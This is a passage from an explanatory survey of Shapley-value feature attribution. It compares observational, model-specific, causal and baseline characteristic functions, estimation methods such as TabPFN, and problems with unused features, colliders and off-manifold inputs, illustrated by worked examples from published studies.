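Generative models learn the conditional distributions without assuming a particular shape. One type, the conditional inference tree, splits the training data into groups by the coalition's features and draws values for the dropped features from the case's group. Each coalition needs its own tree. A variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network, can handle all coalitions at once. It is trained on cases with some of their features hidden and learns to fill them in. Both types can handle numerical features and also categorical ones, which the Gaussian and copula methods cannot handle directly.

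Regression avoids sampling. Since v(S) is the guess of f(x) with the smallest mean squared error given the features in S, a regression that predicts the model's output from those features by minimising squared error estimates v(S) directly. An analyst can fit a separate regression for each coalition, or a single one that takes the coalition as an additional input. The single regression needs a training set with a copy of every row for every coalition except the empty and full ones. With 1,000 rows, that is 254,000 rows for eight features and more than 65 million for sixteen.

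Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared all these methods in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. Most of their simulations used 1,000 training cases, 250 cases to explain, and eight normally distributed features with correlations of up to 0.9 between neighbours. The models ranged from plain linear to non-linear with interactions.

When the features were dependent, the Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate, as expected, because the data met their assumptions. Separate linear regressions did best for the plain linear model but did poorly once the model contained interactions. When the features were independent, ignoring dependence was nearly the best choice, and it also did relatively well with only 100 training cases. The paper recommended the Gaussian and similar methods for data whose distribution an analyst can specify almost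 correctly, and generative models or a regression of the same form as the model being explained for other data.

The computing times differed even more than the errors. In one non-linear experiment, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes to explain 250 predictions, nearly all of it spent running the model almost 16 million times. A flexible method called projection pursuit regression took under two minutes to train and explained all 250 predictions in half a second. Two neural networks needed about 7.5 and 14 hours, mostly for training. These training times made it impractical to train a separate large neural network for every coalition.

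### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model removes most of that training time. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tests TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. TabPFN takes a new data set as part of its input and makes predictions from it without further training. To estimate v(S), an analyst gives TabPFN the training cases with only the features in S, along with the outputs of the model being explained. TabPFN then predicts the output for the case at hand.

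The paper repeats one of the hardest simulations from 2023, a non-linear model with interactions between features. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method. It also beat the generative models at the two highest levels of correlation, but not the Gaussian and copula methods. Those methods lost much of their accuracy when the distribution was not normal. By default, TabPFN averages eight predictions from slightly altered inputs. Using a single prediction reduced the total time from 210 to 64 seconds with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

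The true scores are unknown for real data, so the evaluation used the squared difference between f(x) and the estimated v(S), averaged over cases and coalitions. Lower is better, but even a perfect estimate does not reach zero, because the coalition's feature values seldom determine the output completely. The table shows results for four of the five data sets, with TabPFN applied separately to each coalition. The ranges cover different TabPFN versions and settings.

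| Data set | Features | Model to be explained | Dependence ignored | Best earlier method | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | Projection pursuit regression | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135–1.138 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | Projection pursuit regression | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142–1.148 |
| Diabetes | 10 | Partial least squares | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125–0.126 |
| Wine | 11 | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129–0.145 |

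On the second abalone data set, the best earlier method took almost 12 hours and TabPFN about four minutes, although TabPFN ran on a GPU and the earlier method on a CPU. The gain is negligible on the diabetes data, where the model is linear and separate linear regressions reached 0.126 in two seconds.

The paper describes TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based regression on the last two data sets. This is accurate for the fifth, which is census data with 14 features, but it understates the gap on the wine data. There, TabPFN did little or no better than a method that ignores dependence, while separate random forests reached 0.071. A random forest's output changes in jumps, and TabPFN also did worse with such models in the paper's simulations. The 2023 advice to match the regression to the model still holds.

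### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The main objection to the observational function is that it can give credit to features the model does not use, such as the X-ray in Basu's example. Better estimates of the function do not answer this objection. Janzing and colleagues believe that researchers who improve these estimates, such as Aas and colleagues, are pursuing the wrong goal. They think the function that Lundberg and Lee presented as an approximation was itself the right one.

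Their example has two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores the second feature. The average output is 1/2. Learning the first feature gives the output exactly, but so does learning the second, because it equals the first. The observational values are therefore

v(∅) = 1/2 and v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1, 2}) = x₁.

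The second feature adds x₁ − 1/2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second. Its score is the average of the two, x₁/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when both features are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0. The first feature gets the same score. Under the model-specific function, the second feature gets zero and the first gets the whole difference, x₁ − 1/2.

This breaks none of the Shapley axioms, because they apply to v. The second feature changes v when it joins the empty coalition, so it is not a null player. The symmetry axiom even requires the two scores to be equal, because v({1}) = v({2}). The example violates a different condition that Sundararajan and Najmi call Dummy, under which a feature gets zero if its value never changes the output of f. They accept that the Shapley axioms hold for v, but argue that people naturally want such guarantees for the model. Shapley's theorem therefore cannot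 settle the dispute, which is about whether an explanation should satisfy Dummy.

The problem also appears in real data. The linear model for the 442 diabetes patients uses only body mass index, blood pressure and one serum measurement. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the observational function still gave non-zero scores to the seven features the model does not use.

Even a feature that the model does use can get a score with a surprising sign. In another of their examples, the model is f = 100x + y, and the data contain three equally common cases of (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output. Yet for x = 1, the score of y is about 16.1 when y = 0 and about −7.9 when y = 1, because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so observing y = 0 is evidence of a high output. The scores describe this evidence correctly, but someone who read them as describing the model would think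 that raising y lowers the output.

### The claimed failure of linearity

Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that observational scores violate linearity, which would be a problem for models that average many decision trees. Their example has two features, x and y, and explains a rare case where x = y = 5. In almost all other cases, x is 1, and y is 1 or 2 equally often. The two models are f₁ = y² and f₂ = x.

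They explain f₁ with y as the only feature, so y gets the whole difference between the output of 25 and the average of 2.5, which is 22.5. They explain f₂ with x as the only feature, so y gets nothing. For the sum f₁ + f₂, they use both features. Either value identifies the rare case, so x and y share the difference of 30 − 3.5 equally, and y gets 13.25 rather than 22.5, the sum of its attributions for f₁ and f₂.

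The comparison changes the set of features halfway through. With both features present throughout, y gets half of 22.5, or 11.25, for the first model. For the second, it gets half of 5 − 1, or 2, even though that model does not use it. The two scores add up to 13.25. Linearity always holds when the features and their distribution stay the same, because the conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations, and the Shapley formula is linear in v.

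The paper also reports large failures for a diabetes model made of two small trees. These cannot arise if the explanations of both trees and of their average cover the same ten features and use the same data. The example is still a useful warning that observational scores depend on which features are included in the explanation, even those the model ignores, so an analyst cannot explain each tree with only the features it uses and then add up the results.

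### Proxies for an excluded attribute

Chen and colleagues defend giving credit to unused features, arguing that it can reveal hidden discrimination. Even if a developer leaves a sensitive attribute out of a model, the model can still depend on it through correlated features that serve as proxies. The observational function can then give the excluded attribute a score, which the model-specific function never does.

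To demonstrate this, they used data on 25,535 people from a United States health survey, collected between 1999 and 2014. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, the model-specific function gave it a score of zero, while the observational function gave it non-zero scores. The scores of the other features became relatively smaller. When they explained the same model with only its own four features, the observational scores were close to the model-specific ones.

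The experiment shows that the observational function can detect a connection between an excluded feature and the model's output, but not that it is the best tool for this. The authors note that an analyst could find such proxies with a simple correlation analysis. The score also understates a strong connection. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, the second feature determines the output completely but gets only half the credit. If the data contained nine further copies of it, each of the eleven features would get one eleventh. To measure how well an excluded attribute predicts the output, an analyst can look at v for the coalition that contains only that attribute.

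Sundararajan and Najmi use fairness to argue the opposite. If a law forbids a model from using an attribute and the model does not use it, a non-zero score for that attribute could still lead an auditor to believe that it does. Both arguments are right about what the score can do, because it helps an auditor who asks whether the output differs between groups but misleads one who asks whether the model uses the attribute.

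### Associations created by a common effect

Observational scores can also mislead people who want to learn about the world from a model. *cc-Shapley* shows this with an invented example in which a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose follows the formula

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for people with diabetes and 0 for others. Diabetes affects 15 per cent of patients. C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and breakfast and diabetes are independent.

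A glucose level of 135 by itself raises a patient's probability of diabetes from 15 to 37 per cent. If the patient also had a large breakfast, with C = 85, the breakfast explains much of the reading and the probability falls to 3 per cent. Knowing C changes the probability only when the glucose level is already in the coalition, so the observational score of C is half of 0.03 − 0.37, or −0.17. Glucose scores 0.05. A reader could conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes, although the two are unrelated in this example.

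The association appears because glucose is a collider, a common effect of breakfast and diabetes. Two independent causes become dependent once someone knows the value of their common effect, because evidence for one cause makes the other less necessary to explain that value.

These scores concern the disease itself rather than a model's output. The observational function is the same for both if the model outputs the correct probability of disease given all the features, because averaging these probabilities over the people who have the coalition's values gives the proportion of them with the disease.

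The negative score accurately describes such a model, because at a given glucose level the model's output falls as C rises. The model-specific function also gives C a negative score for this patient. According to *cc-Shapley*, the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues do the same in this example. Switching to another of the three functions does not prevent the mistake of treating an explanation of the model as a finding about the disease.

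The solution that *cc-Shapley* proposes is to observe the feature in question but intervene on the features that are already in the coalition. When feature j joins coalition S, it earns

E[Y ∣ X_j = x_j, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y ∣ do(X_S = x_S)].

Setting a patient's glucose level from outside gives no information about its usual causes. Adding breakfast after glucose therefore still gives no information about diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. The score for glucose remains 0.05. More generally, the paper proves that a feature gets a score of zero if the causal graph implies that it is independent of the target.

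The corrected scores do not satisfy efficiency, so they do not divide up a prediction as scores from the three characteristic functions do. The patient's probability of diabetes is 0.12 below the average, but the two new scores add up to 0.05. The contributions within an order no longer cancel as in the ordinary Shapley formula, because each feature is observed when it joins and then set by intervention when the next feature joins.

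In a second invented example, the features are body mass index, blood glucose and average blood sugar. On its own, a high body mass index is associated with diabetes, but its observational scores indicate a negative association because the two blood measurements are common effects of body mass index and diabetes. The corrected scores restore the positive association.

The authors then generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features and a target. In each, they compared one feature's coefficient before and after adding a second feature. When the second feature was mainly a common effect, conditioning on it usually changed the coefficient substantially, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged.

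A test on real measurements of eight proteins gave a similar but weaker result. One protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target protein when considered alone. Its observational scores were mixed or negative, while its corrected scores were positive. The correct scores for these data are unknown, so the only check was to compare the computed scores with each protein's individual association with the target.

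Such single-feature associations are an imperfect standard, as the authors recognise, because some features are informative only in combination. Suppose that two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Neither feature alone says anything about the target, but together they determine it. (The paper's own example uses 0 and 1 instead, and with those values each feature is already informative by itself.)

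The corrected scores also require a causal graph with no hidden common causes, whereas the observational function does not. For the random linear models, the authors could recover the graph from the data with an algorithm that relies on non-normal noise. For the proteins, they used a graph known from earlier research. They had to fit two prediction models for each feature and coalition, and they did not test any approximation that would make the method practical for many features.

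## Fixing features inside the model

The justification for the model-specific function is a causal argument about the program that makes the prediction, not about the people or things the data describe. Janzing and colleagues developed the argument after rejecting the observational function, which in their example assigned half the credit to an input that the model ignores. They wanted to know which distribution to draw the dropped features' values from instead.

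### Real features and program inputs

The first step is to separate each real feature, such as a person's age, from the input, which is the number the program receives as that age. In ordinary use the two are equal, so people rarely distinguish them, but an analyst can enter 70 for a person who is 40.

Next, they treat the inputs as causes of the output. Their causal graph has an arrow from each real feature to its input and from each input to the output, but no arrows between inputs. The real features may affect each other or share causes in any way. The output is the number that the program returns. The disease or loan default that the program predicts is a different variable, which may even cause the features in the real world.

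The intervention then applies to the inputs in the coalition and to nothing else. Setting the age input to 70 removes the arrow from the person's real age to that input. The person does not grow older, so their income stays the same, and the income input still copies it. All inputs outside the coalition therefore keep the joint distribution that they have in the data. If X stands for the inputs, the expected output is

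E[output ∣ do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

and the right-hand side is the model-specific function.

Pearl's rules for causal graphs lead to the same result. Suppose a hidden common cause makes three inputs dependent. The effect of setting the first one to x₁ is an average over the other two, with each pair of values weighted by how common it is in the whole population:

E[output ∣ do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ f(x₁, x₂, x₃) P(x₂, x₃).

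The observational function uses P(x₂, x₃ ∣ x₁) as the weight, so it mixes the effect of the first input with the information that input's value gives about the other two.

The only causal knowledge the argument requires is that a program's inputs determine its output, so an analyst who knows nothing about how age affects income can still compute the function. Janzing and colleagues say that a 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick already contained their main ideas in a more abstract form. The equation is hard to dispute, but the argument also assumes that an explanation should describe how the program responds to its inputs. Someone who wants to know how the world produced those inputs has no reason to accept that assumption.

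### Pasting values into background rows

The computation follows directly from the formula. For each coalition S, the analyst

1. takes a background sample of K rows from the data,
2. overwrites the coalition's features in every row with the values from the case to be explained,
3. runs the model on the K altered rows, and
4. averages the outputs.

In symbols, v(S) ≈ (1/K) Σ_k f(x_S, x_rest^k), where x_rest^k contains the values of the dropped features in background row k. Every coalition uses the same rows, and there is no conditional distribution to estimate. If the model does not use a feature, overwriting it never changes the output, so the feature scores zero for any background sample.

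Statisticians used this average long before it entered feature attribution. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) point out in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that plotting v for a single feature over all its possible values gives the partial dependence plot, which Friedman described in 2001.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives the example of a moving company whose model recommends applicants who are both male and good at lifting. Of ten past applicants, five are men who lift well, four are men who don't, and one is a woman who doesn't. The task is to explain the model's output of 1 for a man who lifts well.

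The model outputs 1 in five of the ten rows when nothing is overwritten, so v is 0.5 for the empty coalition. Writing "male" into every row changes only the woman's record, and she still fails on lifting, so v stays at 0.5. Writing "good lifter" into every row leaves only the woman without a recommendation, so v is 0.9. The score for being male is therefore half of (0.5 − 0.5) plus half of (1 − 0.9), or 0.05. The score for lifting is half of (0.9 − 0.5) plus half of (1 − 0.5), or 0.45.

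### The linear case

For a linear model, f(x) = b_0 + b_1x_1 + … + b_nx_n, the scores have a simple formula. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

v(S) = b_0 + Σ_{j in S} b_j x_j + Σ_{j not in S} b_j mean_j.

When feature i joins the coalition, b_i x_i replaces b_i mean_i and everything else stays the same. The feature adds b_i(x_i − mean_i) to every coalition, whichever features are already there, so this is also its average contribution:

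φ_i = b_i(x_i − mean_i).

Suppose a model predicts salary, in thousands, as 10 + 0.4 × age + 2 × years of education. The average age is 40 and the average education is 14 years, so the average prediction is 54. A person aged 55 with 13 years of education gets a prediction of 58. Age scores 0.4 × (55 − 40) = 6 and education scores 2 × (13 − 14) = −2, which add up to the difference of 4 from the average prediction. The derivation doesn't use the correlation between age and education, so the scores are the same however strong that correlation is.

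Lundberg and Lee stated this formula only for independent features, because they used the model-specific function to approximate the observational one. The approximation becomes less accurate as the features become more dependent. Janzing and colleagues hold that the model-specific function is itself the correct one. If so, dependence doesn't make the result less accurate, and KernelSHAP needs a different justification but the same code. They also noted that the SHAP package had meanwhile switched to the model-specific function for tree models.

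In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, later argued that neither function is right in general. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the model-specific function the most common one and cites the 2017 SHAP paper for it.

### Tests on linear models

Janzing and colleagues also used the linear formula in their experiments. They took b_i(x_i − mean_i) as the correct score and measured how far each function's scores were from it. They computed the model-specific scores with the Python package SHAP and the observational ones with the R package *shapr*.

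The first experiment used three normally distributed features with means of zero and a random covariance matrix. The first feature's coefficient was zero, and the other two were random. The experiment ran 1,000 times on samples of 1,000 rows, with new coefficients, new covariances and a new case each time. A second experiment had ten features, three with a coefficient of zero.

The third used real smartphone sensor data, with 561 features and 10,299 cases. In each of 1,000 runs, the authors picked four features at random, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained a random case. Because the true distribution was unknown, they estimated the observational scores with the empirical method of Aas and colleagues, which gives more weight to rows that resemble the case being explained.

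The paper shows the errors as histograms, without averages or other summary statistics. It presents these results as numerical evidence that the model-specific function is the better choice, and notes that this function's most precise scores were mainly for features with a coefficient of zero.

This is weak evidence, because the experiments measure error against the model-specific score. With a finite background sample, the algorithm returns b_i times the difference between x_i and the sample mean. Its only error is b_i times the gap between the sample mean and the true mean, which is small with 1,000 rows and zero when b_i is zero. Observational scores would show error even if the analyst computed them perfectly, because they measure a different quantity. Aas and colleagues had the reverse problem, because they measured KernelSHAP's error against observational scores. Neither set of experiments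 can show which quantity an explanation should report.

### Dependence among the dropped features

The model-specific function preserves the dependence among features outside the coalition, because each background row supplies all of their values together. If tall people in the data tend to be heavy, they remain so in the altered rows, as long as height and weight are both outside the coalition. Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that the intervention leaves this dependence intact. Basu writes that they obtain the function by assuming "complete independence" among the features, which is a common misreading.

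Basu's own figures agree with them, so Basu calculated the function correctly despite describing it wrongly. In the example of smoking and cancer, the model-specific scores add up to 0.9904, because the average output is 0.0096, the actual share of people who both smoke and have cancer. If smoking and cancer were independent, that share would be 0.3 × 0.0117 = 0.0035, and the scores would add up to 0.9965.

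A formula from Hiabu and colleagues shows where the dependence enters. Their model is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, and both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of ρ. The first feature's model-specific score is

x₁ + x₁x₂ − ρ.

The correlation appears because both features are outside the empty coalition, where the average of x₁x₂ is ρ. For a case with x₁ = 1, x₂ = −0.7 and ρ = 0.3, the first feature's score is 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0. The model uses this feature, but the feature's own effect of 0.4 and its half of the interaction, −0.4, cancel out. Unused features always score zero under this function, but so can features that the model uses.

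Quantitative Input Influence, from the 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick, does treat all features as independent. It draws each dropped feature separately from that feature's own distribution. For linear models this gives the same scores as taking all the dropped features from one row, because the average of a sum depends only on the separate averages. Sundararajan and Najmi show that it makes a difference when features interact, using the model x₁x₂ and two features that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 if the features come from the same row and 0.25 if they are drawn separately.

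In the hiring example, sex and lifting ability are drawn separately, with a 90 per cent chance of a man and a 50 per cent chance of a good lifter. Some of the good lifters drawn are women, although no past applicant was a woman who lifts well, so the average output falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Being male then scores 0.075 and lifting scores 0.475. These scores add up to 0.55, but the applicant's output is only 0.5 above the real average. With three or more features, separate draws also change v for coalitions that leave out at least two of them.

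Analysts in the study *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless rated separate draws the clearest of the variants they saw. The paper suggests that people find this logic easier to follow than complex distributions, but warns that separate draws produce even more unrealistic inputs than joint draws do.

### Unequal scores for equal values

The hiring model treats its two features the same way, and the applicant meets both conditions, yet lifting scores nine times as much as being male. Sundararajan and Najmi object to results like this, arguing that a reader who sees two different scores may conclude that the model treats the features differently. In their earlier example, a model adds two independent features that equal 2 with probabilities p and q and otherwise equal 1. The linear formula explains the scores of 1 − p and 1 − q. The first feature's mean is 1 + p, so a value of 2 scores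 2 − (1 + p) = 1 − p. Switching to the observational function would not help, because the features are independent.

The formula also supports Janzing and colleagues' reply that the value further from its mean deserves more credit, since a value exactly at its mean contributes nothing. The asymmetry they find in v also comes from the means, because v is 2 + mean₂ for the coalition of the first feature alone and 2 + mean₁ for the coalition of the second alone.

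Merrick and Taly show that a model-specific score is the average of many simpler scores, each comparing the case with a single background row, because Shapley values are linear in v. This result helps to judge the dispute, and the table applies it to the hiring example.

| Background row | Share of rows | Score for being male | Score for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a good lifter | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
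| Man, not a good lifter | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

When the applicant differs from a past applicant in both sex and lifting, the two features share the credit equally. Lifting gets more on average because four past applicants differ from him only in lifting, and none differs from him only in sex. The inequality comes from the data, as Janzing and colleagues say. But Sundararajan and Najmi are right to worry that such scores will be misunderstood. An auditor who saw a score of 0.05 for being male might think that sex hardly matters to a model that rejects every woman.

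The result in another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples has a similar cause. A feature x equals 1, 2 or 3 equally often and is independent of y. When x = 2, its score is about 0.03 in the model √x + y, because √2 is slightly above the average of √x, but zero in the model x + y, because 2 is exactly the average of x. The second model responds more strongly to x everywhere in the data, so a feature can get a smaller score in a model that relies on it more.

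### Comparing with a single baseline

An analyst can avoid the influence of the data by comparing the case with one chosen input, the baseline x′. The characteristic function is then v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest). Sundararajan and Najmi call this Baseline Shapley and support it with a uniqueness theorem. Shapley's own theorem applies only once someone has chosen v, but theirs covers the whole step from model to scores. Apart from technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies Dummy (unused features score zero), Linearity (for weighted sums of models) and three further axioms:

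- Symmetry: if the model treats two features alike, and they have equal values in the case and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.
- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the scores.
- Demand monotonicity: if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising its value in the case never lowers its score.

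The proof treats attribution as the economic problem of dividing a service's cost among its users. Scale invariance permits shifting and flipping the features so that the baseline is zero and the case has no negative values. Linearity permits writing the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease. Each can be treated as a cost function, and economists had already proved that only one rule for dividing such costs satisfies the axioms.

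The theorem does not rule out methods based on other axioms, which some people may prefer. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the unique method is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the case. Proportionality requires that, when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the feature values. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ with a baseline of zero and feature values of 5 and 1, Integrated Gradients gives scores of 180 and 36, which have the same 5 to 1 ratio as the features. Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

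The theorem also leaves the choice of baseline open. Sundararajan and Najmi see this freedom as useful. For example, an analyst who wants to tell a rejected loan applicant what they could change can choose a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age then scores zero, and the other features account for the whole difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline. When no baseline is clearly better than the rest, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest drawing many at random and averaging the scores. If the baselines are rows of the data, this again amounts to using the model-specific function.

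### Choosing the reference distribution

The scores compare the case with the background rows, so Merrick and Taly advise choosing rows that fit the question. To explain why a student's work got a B+, for example, they would compare it with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with everyone's.

This was tried on a model of loan defaults with five features. The model gave one high-income applicant a score of 0.28, too high for acceptance. The table compares this applicant first with all applicants and then only with those the lender would accept.

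| Background rows | Average output | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The number of recently opened accounts matters most in both rows. But three features that seem irrelevant in the comparison with all applicants contribute to the gap between this applicant and the accepted ones.

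A uniform distribution gives every possible value the same weight, which may seem fairer. In the hiring example, it makes the two scores equal, at 0.375 each. On census data, however, Merrick and Taly found that it put nearly all the credit on capital gains, with a score of −0.79 for a person who had none. More than 90 per cent of people in the data have no capital gains, but a uniform draw almost never gives exactly zero, so the explanation compared this person with people of a kind that is rare in the data.

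Even with suitable rows, an average score can hide large positive and negative scores that cancel out. For a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 rentals, but it had the largest absolute score in more than 60 per cent of the comparisons with single rows. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is the mean of the single-row scores plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of rows. For the hour, this interval was −36 to 15 with 100 rows and 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set.

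Small background samples can also change the ranking of the features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions several times with different samples of 100 rows. In one example, a model refused a loan with high confidence, and the three most important features in one run were all different from those in another. The researchers do not attribute all of the variation to the background rows, because the software also sampled coalitions at random.

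*RelShap* (2026) says that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect as long as its distribution matches that of the training data. This claim concerns the choice between the training set and the full data set, so it does not conflict with the results for small samples. It also does not apply when an analyst deliberately compares a case with a special group, such as accepted applicants.

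### Features that act only through other features

Because the model-specific function separates inputs from real features, its scores leave out a feature's effects on other features. In Basu's earlier example of a gene that makes people more likely to smoke, the gene's model-specific score is zero if the model predicts lung cancer from smoking alone. If the model uses both the gene and chest pain, which cancer causes, the gene gets credit as an input but none for making cancer, and therefore chest pain, more likely. Basu concludes that the function cannot fully explain why the model predicts that a person is likely to have lung cancer.

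Janzing and colleagues exclude such effects deliberately because they want to explain the model, not the world outside it. But readers can easily take a score of zero to mean that changing the feature won't affect the prediction. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from blood pressure and ignores weight. Weight scores zero, yet a person who loses weight may lower their blood pressure, and with it the model's prediction.

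## Predictions at unrealistic inputs

An analyst computes model-specific scores by pasting the coalition's values into background rows and leaving the other entries unchanged. If the features depend on each other, many of the altered rows combine values that never occur together. The scores are then based partly on the model's output for people who could not exist.

Suppose that height and arm span follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.85, and that we measure both in standard deviations from the mean. We want to explain the prediction for a person with a value of 2 on both. For the coalition that contains only height, the analyst sets height to 2 in every background row, and half of these rows have a below-average arm span. Among real people with a height of 2, arm span has a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 0.53, so only about 6 in 10,000 have a below-average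 one. Half of the outputs in the average come from combinations that are very rare in the training data. Researchers call such inputs off-manifold because they lie outside the data manifold, the region that real cases occupy.

### Models that differ only where there are no data

The earlier example from Janzing and colleagues has two features that are each 0 or 1 and always equal, so the data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The table compares three models that all give the same output as one another on each of these inputs. The scores are for the input (1, 1), with x₁'s score first.

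| Model | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Model-specific scores | Observational scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₁, except for an output of 5 at (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 and −1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

No test on real data can tell these models apart, yet their model-specific scores differ widely. The scores of 1.5 and −1 come from the model's output of 5 at (1, 0). Setting x₁ = 1 in every row produces (1, 0) half of the time and (1, 1) otherwise, so v is (5 + 1)/2 = 3. That is far above the average output of 0.5, so x₂ gets a negative score to bring the total back down to 1. The observational function never runs the model on (1, 0) or (0, 1), so its scores are identical for all three models.

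*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives a general version of this argument. If d hidden variables generate n features with very little noise, the features of every real case satisfy n − d equations, such as x₁ − x₂ = 0 above. Adding the left side of any of these equations to any of the model's n inputs changes the model's formula but not its output for real cases. The resulting family of models has n(n − d) dimensions, or 48 for eight body measurements that depend on two hidden variables. Checks on real data cannot detect the differences between these models, so anyone who controls a model can alter its attribution scores while leaving its real predictions almost unchanged.

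Taufiq and colleagues point out that the causal function can also run the model on unrealistic inputs. In the earlier example of season and temperature, when the temperature is set to 30 degrees, a quarter of the draws are winter days at 30 degrees. In a graph without hidden common causes, this happens only when a coalition leaves out a cause of one of its members, because otherwise the causal function equals the observational one.

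### Experiments on the data manifold

Frye and colleagues compared the model-specific and observational functions on several data sets. They mostly used global scores, for which they explained the probability that the model gives to the correct class in each case and averaged the results over all cases. Apart from a term for how common each class is, these scores add up to the accuracy the model would have if it picked classes at random according to its predicted probabilities. Frye and colleagues therefore read a global score as a feature's share of this accuracy.

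A neural network trained on data from 49,000 people in the 1994 US census predicted from 13 features whether someone earned more than $50,000, and was right for 85 per cent of test cases. Further training penalised any change in the network's output when the entry for sex changed. The resulting network made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data and was equally accurate, but the model-specific score for sex fell to zero. The observational scores of the two networks were similar.

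Frye and colleagues conclude that the model-specific function hid a bias that both networks share. This is right if bias means that predictions differ between men and women. But the new network no longer responds to the entry for sex, so a score of zero describes it correctly. The disagreement is again about how to score features that a model doesn't use.

A test on outliers gives stronger evidence, because the correct explanation is known. The test used 10,000 generated cases with 20 features. In 99 per cent of cases, all the features were noisy copies of a single hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1 per cent, the first five features copied the opposite value. An outlier detector identified every such case. A correct explanation should give the five largest scores to the first five features. A quarter of the model-specific explanations failed to do this with very little noise,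 and two thirds failed with the most noise. The observational function failed far less often.

The errors arise because pasting creates outliers. If the coalition contains a few normal features with the value 1, about half of the background rows supply zeros for the rest, and the detector flags the mixture. The coalition then appears suspicious although its features are normal. An outlier detector is an extreme case because it is designed to react to unusual combinations, so these error rates may not apply to other models.

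In another experiment, a random forest used answers to ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD. Because so few combinations of answers were possible, the researchers could compute the observational function by exact matching. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 sets of features and used its accuracy as v. The resulting scores agreed with the observational scores of the original forest. This supports the claim that observational scores show which features carry information about the outcome. It also supports the critics' claim that these scores describe the data more than they describe any particular model.

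Model-specific global scores can be negative. Frye and colleagues built an example in which severely ill patients get more intensive treatment and die more often, although treatment slightly lowers the death rate at any given severity. Treatment then has a negative model-specific score and a positive observational one. Similarly, one measurement had a large negative score in a network that classified abalone (a kind of sea snail) by age from eight closely related measurements. Someone who read these scores as shares of accuracy would wrongly conclude that the feature made the model worse, so this reading suits only the observational function.

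The researchers also measured how well v(S) predicts the model's full output, using the mean squared difference over cases and coalitions. For the observational function, they trained a second network to predict the output from partial inputs.

| Data set | Model-specific | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0121 |

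The observational function minimises this difference by definition, so the table measures how far apart the two functions are and can't establish which one explains better. The relative gap is widest for the digits, where pasting pixels from one image into another produces meaningless patterns. The model-specific scores for the digits came mainly from very large coalitions, which leave few pixels to replace. The observational scores traced the pen strokes more clearly, but that does not necessarily mean they describe the network more accurately.

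### Why someone might want these outputs

Defenders of the model-specific function can reply that a model's outputs at unusual inputs are part of its behaviour, and that someone debugging it may want to see them. A sensor can fail and report zero, a clerk can swap two entries, and next year's customers may have combinations of features that last year's did not. An explanation that ignored the output of 5 at (1, 0) would hide a fault that could matter if that input occurred.

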